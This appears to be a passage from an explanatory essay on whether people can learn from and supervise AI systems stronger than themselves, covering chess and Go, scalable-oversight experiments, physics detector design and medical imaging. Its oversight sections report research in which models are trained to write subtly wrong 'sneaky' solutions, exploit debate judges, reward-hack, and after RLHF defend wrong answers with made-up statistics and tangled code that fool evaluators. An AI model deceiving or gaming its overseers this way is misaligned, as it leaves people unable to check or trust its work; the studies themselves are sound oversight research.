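Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. Before studying it, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but missed some of the ideas behind it. After studying it, the same player considered AlphaZero's pawn move in a new puzzle but rejected it because Black could try to keep the extra material with a rook move. In AlphaZero's line, the pawn then advances two more squares to weaken Black's position. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably didn't learn this concept.

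The players' comments are sometimes more informative than their scores. In one puzzle AlphaZero, playing Black, put a bishop on f5. The grandmaster asked what would happen if White later answered with a bishop move that wasn't in AlphaZero's line, and guessed that the idea was to advance Black's h-pawn. When Schut and colleagues examined the question, their line contained the same pawn move. Working out the right reply to a move that AlphaZero hadn't shown is a small example of extending a result, which is stronger evidence of understanding than recognising a similar puzzle.

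### How far the grandmasters' results go

With only four players, chance could have had a large effect. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, an estimate of how much such an average varies by chance. That standard error looks too small. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85 give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

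More seriously, the study had no control group. The players might have improved because they had learned to expect strange, slow moves from AlphaZero, rather than because they had learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for surprising ideas all the time. Their test on networks was better designed because it included a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too before attempting the new puzzles.

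The experiment would also need such a group to meet Michie's criterion, which requires people to do better than they would by studying the data alone. Here the data are AlphaZero's games, and the machine contributed by picking out positions that belong together. The experiment doesn't show whether this selection helped. DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games, but the puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to new players and add the missing comparison.

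The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't always the same as good chess. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 while the grandmaster preferred other moves. Schut and colleagues concede that the puzzle taught little, because many other moves were viable. The scoring could also miss learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

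In another endgame, AlphaZero, playing Black, offered a pawn exchange that led to an immediate draw. The grandmaster understood the move but thought a person shouldn't play it in that position. The game was a draw with best play, but White's position was difficult to defend, and Black could have kept trying to win without risk. AlphaZero's training assumed an equally strong opponent, so it didn't favor draws that a human might fail to hold.

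The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples, and these may also be easier for people. Some of the concepts they discarded were probably too familiar or too narrow to be worth teaching, but others may have been useful and hard to convey. The method also misses any concept that a weighted sum can't represent. Schut and colleagues chose some of the world's best players as students because they suspected only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn such concepts. They say other players might need a different kind of teaching.

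The grandmasters received no explanation in words. They had to work out the reasons for the moves they saw in a limited time, and they couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Participants in the 2018 experiment needed a stated definition because examples alone were not enough. The grandmasters might therefore be able to learn some of the concepts they missed if someone could put those concepts into words.

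## Experiments in which weaker judges assess a stronger model's explanations

The grandmasters had to work out the reasons for AlphaZero's moves themselves. Language models can give reasons in words, and researchers have tested whether people, or weaker models standing in for people, can use those reasons to tell right answers from wrong ones. This work is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. An encouraging early paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model about difficult questions did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

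People can benefit from an unreliable model as long as they notice many of its mistakes. Noticing them may become harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make a model's solutions legible, meaning that a reader with limited skill and time could follow and check them. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

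The team's remedy used two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover that wrote solutions and a much smaller verifier that scored how convincing they were. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher. They then trained the prover in a helpful role, in which it was rewarded most for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded most for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. For the next round, they added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

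The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one, about a boy selling lemonade, included speculation that his relatives had pressured him into it. A later one concerned two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution added up the rooms, gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and put each flatmate's share at $100. The only error was in the division, which should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

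Kirchner and colleagues then collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 people, again with 45 seconds per solution. People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

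The researchers suspect their experiment overstates the tax. One model could find the answer in whatever way works best, and a second could turn its working into a readable justification. This would help people verify the answer, but the justification might not faithfully describe how the first model found it.

The method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training computation. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and one prover answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover also led to poor solutions. Better settings might have helped in both cases, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. That would be worrying for people facing a system far more capable than they are.

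The experiment also needed problems with known answers, and the ones it used were easy even in 2024. Anyone who remembers primary-school arithmetic could have found the error in the paint solution with a few more minutes, so the human test measured how well people check solutions in a hurry.

More recent training methods add a critic, so the judge sees an objection before deciding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe that study as providing the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also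 mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Better methods may only delay the point at which oversight fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

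### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The theory of debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. The judge read the debate but not the story, then chose an answer.

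Other judges questioned a single model, called a consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A third group saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | Question only | Consultant | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figure for people who had the full story comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues think it is probably too low for their questions. Even so, debate gave people most of the benefit of reading the story.

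Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having each write 16 versions of an argument and using another model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Judges' verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is probably because a story contains more passages that support the right answer, so a skilful debater on that side has more evidence to cite. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent to bring those passages up.

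Human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not help. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater defending the right answer, who had usually picked poor quotations. In those cases, the judges could have understood the evidence if it had been presented well.

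The quotation checker was essential. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it a dishonest debater could have made up a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

### When the judge can see all the evidence

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read a short story. They already had the concepts they needed to understand quotations from it. People reading a superhuman system's argument, however, might not understand its decisive step even if they could see the whole argument.

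In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with weaker language models as judges. In six of the sets, the judges saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability. In the other three, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets. On the three with a hidden text, they were also more accurate with debate than when they answered alone without the text, but not more accurate than judges who could read it. Where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the weaker model answer by itself.

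This result is the most discouraging one for the hope that debate will let people supervise a superhuman system. Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Developers train language models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate without hidden information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong.

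Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right half the time. If the consultant chose its own answers and got 90% of them right, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised the usual form of consultancy as a benchmark for similar reasons.

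Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a consultant as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debates, judges were slightly less likely than in consultancy to accept a right choice, but much more likely to reject a wrong one. If developers used these verdicts for training, consultancy would reward a model's mistakes, while debate would correct some of them.

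The newest experiments with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, used no hidden text. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among participants who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

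The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. Judges who were only guessing would tend to move from 41% towards 50% if they answered again without any debate. Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and both started slightly above 50%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing but means that about four in ten judges still chose the wrong statement.

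Combining several people's verdicts and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, the best result in the study. Discussion among the judges made almost no difference.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply what they had read to a different question. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In this condition, 50.6% of judges answered the first question correctly before the debate and 58.4% answered the new one correctly after it, but this difference could be due to chance. The test comes closer than the others to measuring understanding, since judges had to use what they had learned. But it is easy, because someone who has learned only that supersonic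 airliners existed can guess the second answer.

Debate had mixed effects when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Weaker models are therefore unreliable substitutes for people in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues' disappointing results might have been different with human judges, and good results with model judges might not carry over to people.

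Most of these experiments create the gap between judge and expert by hiding a text from the judge, limiting time or choosing an obscure topic. They show how far an explanation can make up for a lack of information or effort. None of the human experiments tests what happens when the judge lacks a concept. Researchers could test this by running debates about algebra for judges who have never learned it, and teaching half of them the relevant rules first. If debate helped only those who were taught, the missing concepts would have been the obstacle. The debaters could also try to teach the rules during the debate, which would show whether an explanation can supply a concept as well as a fact.

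### Training on approval

Developers usually train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. This rewards a good explanation only to the extent that people can recognise that it is good.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, with about 7 billion weights, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used two models to score the answers, one built from people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. Because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests for a program, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed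 the two easiest tests in the set.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The training barely changed the models' accuracy but considerably changed the evaluators' error rates.

| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
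|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The evaluators could see the passage, but a typical one has about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. People with more time would probably have made fewer mistakes. But the evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so the increase in errors didn't come from carelessness.

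After the training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. They had often contradicted themselves or offered irrelevant evidence, but now their arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Their programs were also more tangled, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the version written before the training.

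When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Kirchner and colleagues had found that rewarding correctness alone can make solutions unreadable. The reward Kirchner's team used avoided both problems by combining correctness with a verifier's approval, but developers can only use it where they know the right answers.

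The experiment is limited because its models were small and are now old, and because two easy tests are a crude substitute for human approval of a program. Wen and colleagues checked the substitute, though, and found that its results matched people's judgements almost as well as those judgements matched one another.

### Persuasion without understanding

A more persuasive model can lead people to the truth in a debate about a story, but it can also persuade them regardless of what is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

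The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, a model raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

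The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

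Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Policy proposals have no established right answers, so the study can't show whether the models led people towards or away from the truth. It also didn't test whether anyone understood the issues better. But it does show why changing your mind or feeling that you've learned something isn't a reliable measure of understanding. Researchers who judged the explanations by either measure would have given inaccurate claims about as much credit as accurate ones.

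To measure understanding separately, researchers could have people solve new problems alone, as the grandmasters did, or show some of them a version of the explanation that contains an error. People who understand the explanation should accept the sound version and reject the flawed one, whereas people who are merely persuaded might become more likely to accept either. The checkers in Kirchner and colleagues' study faced this second kind of test, and Wen and colleagues' results show how badly people can do on it.

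People resist false arguments better when they already know something about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true and false answers to factual questions. Among people who weren't confident in their first answer, the false arguments were as persuasive as the true ones. The false arguments were less persuasive only among people who were already confident in the correct answer. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Nobody would have the prior knowledge that protected people in these experiments on a question that only a superhuman system had answered.

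## What happened in fields that work with superhuman programs

Experiments with human learners and judges usually give people a few minutes or hours with a machine's explanation. Professional Go players have worked for years with programs that beat them, and some physicists and doctors use programs that do one part of their job better than they can. Their records show what people learn from these programs when they have time and good reason to try, though nobody controlled what help they received.

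### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line.

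Players call this move a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory there and the attacker gets influence over the centre. Professionals often played shoulder hits on the fourth line, but they thought one on the fifth gave the opponent too much territory. Commentators wondered at first whether AlphaGo's move was a mistake. One of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and four of the five in the match.

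Professionals later found reasons for move 37. The stone kept White low on the right side while helping Black in the centre, and it was well placed to support the fighting that spread across the board from the lower left. Go players already had all of these concepts but had misjudged the value of the trade, so they could understand the move even though it was new to them.

However, explaining a winning move afterwards is much easier than finding the next one. Lee said that AlphaGo's play "made me question human creativity" and that he had to study Go more. A better test of understanding is whether he and other professionals then played better in positions they had not seen AlphaGo play.

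### Seventy-one years of professional moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose a move and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. They scored the quality of the player's move as 100 minus the difference between the two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

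To measure novelty, they looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their collection. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. They looked only at the first 60 moves and subtracted the novel move's number from 60, so this game would score 50, and a game that departed from known play sooner would score higher.

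Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty also jumped. It had been declining slowly for decades because the larger the collection grows, the more moves players need to reach a sequence that isn't already in it.

Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to try new moves, and that this may have improved their decisions. Their figures only modestly support the claim about better decisions. Before superhuman AI, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap. But each game has only one novel move among its first 60, so these moves directly account for about 3% of the total improvement. New moves may also have led to positions that players handled better, but the comparison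 doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the gain in quality.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the evaluations

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study with two of the same researchers, separates two stages in what players could learn from. AlphaGo showed only its moves, and professionals had to guess at the plans behind them. Leela Zero, an open-source program that appeared in October 2017, and similar programs showed candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning after each, and the expected continuation. Players could also check what the program would do if they chose a different move.

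*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with Leela Zero's choices. From 2014 to 2020, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points. This loss barely shrank in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but fell markedly once Leela Zero was available.

The team also studied male players during their 18 to 24 months of South Korean military service, when they had no access to the programs. Those players didn't improve significantly after Leela Zero's release, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that professionals were getting better for some other reason. But conscripts also miss tournaments and practice with colleagues, which may explain some of the difference.

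The researchers conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. The timing fits, but Leela Zero gave players more than access to its reasoning. AlphaGo left a limited number of games to study. With Leela Zero, players could enter any position, including one from their own games, try a move and see at once how much it hurt their chances of winning. This gave them far more examples, suited to their needs, and immediate feedback. They had also had more than a year to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by then.

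Nobody can separate these causes by watching professionals, because the same software supplied all of them at once. An experiment could separate them by giving some players a program that shows only its move in any position they enter, and giving others one that also shows its evaluations and planned lines. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles saw planned lines but couldn't try their own moves, so this experiment would also help explain why they learned only some of AlphaZero's concepts.

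Leela Zero's display also doesn't explain moves in words. It might show that a move lowers the chance of winning by eight percentage points and which reply best exploits it, but the player has to work out why that reply is strong. If the professionals came to understand anything, they worked out the explanations themselves. This is somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that experts can learn from a system that can't explain itself, provided they can query it freely. Learning this way would be much harder in a field where each question takes a year of laboratory work to answer.

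### Understanding or memorised openings

A player could improve by memorising the program's opening moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways, using their 71 years of games.

- About 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose after 2016, although these can't be memorised copies of KataGo's best moves.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the opening.
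- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just left the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

The researchers also checked whether players had copied the new sequences from AI. They added 600,000 moves from games KataGo played against itself to the data, dated as if they were played just before superhuman AI arrived. Human play after 2016 still looked almost as novel as it had without the added moves.

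These tests rule out the possibility that players are simply reciting whole games from memory. They are less good at detecting memorised corner sequences, and Go players mostly study openings one corner at a time. A single stone in the far corner makes the whole-board position new, but the player can still use a memorised sequence in the near corner. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be one the player learned from Leela Zero or from KataGo's second choice.

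After AlphaGo, professional Go players changed their corner play through a mix of memorising moves and understanding them. They used to avoid invading an opponent's corner early at the point where the third lines cross, because the invader gained a little territory and the opponent gained a strong wall facing the centre. DeepMind's programs made this invasion often, and it soon became common in professional games. Players then found a reason why it worked. Traditional sequences ended with an exchange on the second line that repaired weaknesses in the wall. The programs often left this exchange out, which kept the wall weak and let the invader play elsewhere first. A professional can copy the sequence without knowing this, but one who knows it can also judge when the wall is worth more than usual and the invasion is a mistake.

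Results by stage of the game suggest that the learning had limits. In the Korean data, play improved in each player's first 50 moves but not from the 51st to the 140th. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 749,190 professional moves, also reports the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. Memorised sequences help most in openings, which resemble one another more than later positions do. But general ideas, such as what a shoulder hit gives up, also matter most while the board is open. Later moves depend more on calculating exact sequences, and someone who understands the program's ideas perfectly may still be unable to calculate as far ahead as it does.

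*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. Diversity could fall even as novelty rose if players left the old sequences earlier and then converged on the same new ideas. Players would probably converge if the program's ideas were better, but also if they copied those ideas without being able to judge the alternatives.

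Professionals probably learned something general, since their moves improved in positions they couldn't have seen before. How much of it they could explain or correct is unknown, because the records don't include the reasons for their moves. Researchers could measure this directly by asking professionals to predict, before consulting the program, when a move it often plays would be wrong.

### Detectors that a program designed

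Go players know every rule that the program uses. In a similar case in physics, a program searched arrangements of ordinary parts and found some that puzzled people who had spent their careers studying such arrangements.

LIGO's two American observatories detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as two black holes colliding. Each observatory sends laser light back and forth along two four-kilometre arms that form an L. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which changes how the light from the two arms combines.

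*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a program called Urania that searches for better detector designs. Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which are partly transparent mirrors that divide light. It can change the transparency of each part, the distances between parts, the power of the lasers and many other settings. A mirror that lets nearly all light through has almost no effect, so the program can turn one layout into another by changing these settings gradually. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings to adjust.

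Urania searches for detector designs that are as sensitive as possible over a chosen range of frequencies, with penalties for light intense enough to damage the equipment. A simulator calculates each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies in the range. When Krenn and colleagues tested fewer, the program produced designs that were very sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies. People who accepted the scores without looking at the designs would have been badly misled about sensitivity over the whole range.

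For comparison, Krenn and colleagues took Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, and tuned more than 50 of its settings for each range. A design that beat this version therefore needed a better layout and not only better settings. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found at least 50 that did. The best improved on the tuned Voyager as follows:

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity |
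|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These are the largest gains within each range, and the averages are lower. The best supernova design averages 1.6 times the tuned Voyager's sensitivity, and the best neutron-star design averages 4.1 times. Even so, a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can pick up the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space and should register about 69 times as many events.

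All of these figures come from simulations. Adhikari gave a much smaller estimate for the existing observatories. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known the program's ideas.

### How physicists worked out why the designs work

Adhikari described Urania's first designs as a mess that people couldn't comprehend. Krenn and colleagues made some of them understandable by removing parts. To find unnecessary parts, they made each mirror or beam splitter as transparent or as reflective as possible and checked whether the design's sensitivity changed much. They also removed spaces between parts and replaced groups of mirrors that only shifted the timing of the light with a single mirror. Then they let the program adjust what was left.

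The paper explains three designs in detail. In the supernova design, light from the arms enters a ring containing two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, so the pressure of the laser light moves them, and their movement in turn affects the light. To test whether this mattered, the researchers simulated the same design with infinitely heavy mirrors. They found that the moving mirrors made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. Physicists already knew this effect as an optical spring, but had used it only in LIGO's standard layout.

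The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the design, which is good evidence that it is correct. It is an explanation of the detector, not of how Urania found it. Urania only improves a set of numbers step by step, and isn't a neural network with concepts of its own.

Another design took months to understand. According to Quanta Magazine, it sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the detector, and Adhikari said he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had suggested it. His team eventually realised that the design was probably using a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice.

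Simplifying a design can also make it worse. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three, and Krenn and colleagues gave up half of its sensitivity to get a version they could explain. Halving the sensitivity reduces the volume of space a detector can observe, and so the number of events it detects, to about an eighth. This loss resembles the "legibility tax" in OpenAI's experiments with mathematical solutions, except that physicists could study the simple version and then build the more sensitive one.

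Most of the designs have no such explanation. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* states that many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. However, most of the designs the team examined share an unusual L-shaped layout, with a laser feeding each arm from the side, and the team does understand that layout. The researchers chose which designs to study and may have started with those that looked easiest to simplify, so their three successes are weak evidence of how many of the rest people could eventually explain. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that understanding such designs will require new analysis tools.

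Physicists could test an unexplained detector by building it, but that would be expensive. Understanding a design helps them find problems that the simulator leaves out. The simplified designs with very short cavities had far too much noise from heat in the mirror coatings. In a longer cavity, the laser beam covers a wider spot on the mirror, which averages out more of this noise. The researchers therefore raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the program again. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other effects that the program doesn't yet include, such as heat in the mirrors' suspensions and the difficulty of keeping the mirrors aligned.

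Krenn has also used programs to design smaller experiments. Quanta Magazine reports that he was convinced one design, for linking particles of light, must be wrong. His team checked it mathematically and found that it used an idea from another part of optics, and in December 2024 a group in China confirmed it by building the experiment. The form of a program's output also affects how easily physicists can understand it. Scientific American reports that Krenn's team needed days or weeks to understand the output of an early program, MELVIN, but could understand that of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once, because THESEUS produced its results in a form that was easier to read.

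Every case that physicists have explained turned out to involve a known principle in an unfamiliar setting, so these successes can't show whether people could learn a principle that was new to physics. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears that science may come to rely on theories that predict well but that nobody can understand, much as players trust a chess program's move because the program wins. The unexplained detectors are a mild version of this, because physicists understand the mirrors, the lasers and the equations in the simulator even though nobody understands the designs.

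### Cues in medical images

Doctors have less theory to work from, because nobody has a complete set of equations for the human body. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a neural network could infer a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had never been able to do this. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the network highlighted the blood vessels, the centre of the retina and the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they didn't show which features of those places mattered.

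In 2023 Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues trained their own network, used such maps to see what it seemed to respond to, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine appeared again in a third. Male eyes had, for example, longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and did significantly better afterwards.

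This comes close to a complete example of people learning from a machine. The network showed that there was a difference to find, people put it into words, independent photographs confirmed it, and doctors learned to use it. But the five features may not accurately explain how the network tells the eyes apart, because it could rely mainly on something else. To test that, researchers would have to alter the features in photographs and see whether its answer changes, as the physicists did with the weight of the mirrors.

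Researchers have had less success explaining how networks recognise race. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, something radiologists can't do. They tested obvious explanations, including body size, breast density and differences in disease, but none came close to accounting for the result. The networks could still predict race after filtering had removed so much of an image that people could no longer tell it was an X-ray.

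The networks may use many faint differences spread over the whole image rather than a single cue, just as the top-quark networks may get their advantage from many small corrections. William Lotter found in 2024 that the way hospitals take and process X-rays also influences these predictions. A doctor who learned a cue of this kind would learn about hospital equipment rather than the body. A network that diagnoses disease could use the same information without anyone noticing, and make worse decisions for some groups of patients.

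In January 2026, Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of neural networks, and Prima Mente, which develops AI for brain diseases, reported a biomarker (a measurable sign of a disease) for Alzheimer's. They found it by examining a network that predicts the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, whereas the retinal study worked from maps drawn over images. The companies concluded that the network relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, so doctors don't need a new concept to understand the finding, and laboratories can measure the lengths without using the network. Laboratories will have to check that differences in length come from the disease, because the way a clinic stores and handles blood can also change the lengths.

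## Case reports from mathematics: the AI-written proofs of 2026

Confirming the Alzheimer's finding will take new blood samples from many patients. A mathematical result can be much easier to confirm, because a small computer program can check every step of a proof even if nobody understands it. In the second half of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous conjectures. For two of the best-known conjectures, proof-checking programs accepted a proof before mathematicians could explain it.

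### The four-colour theorem

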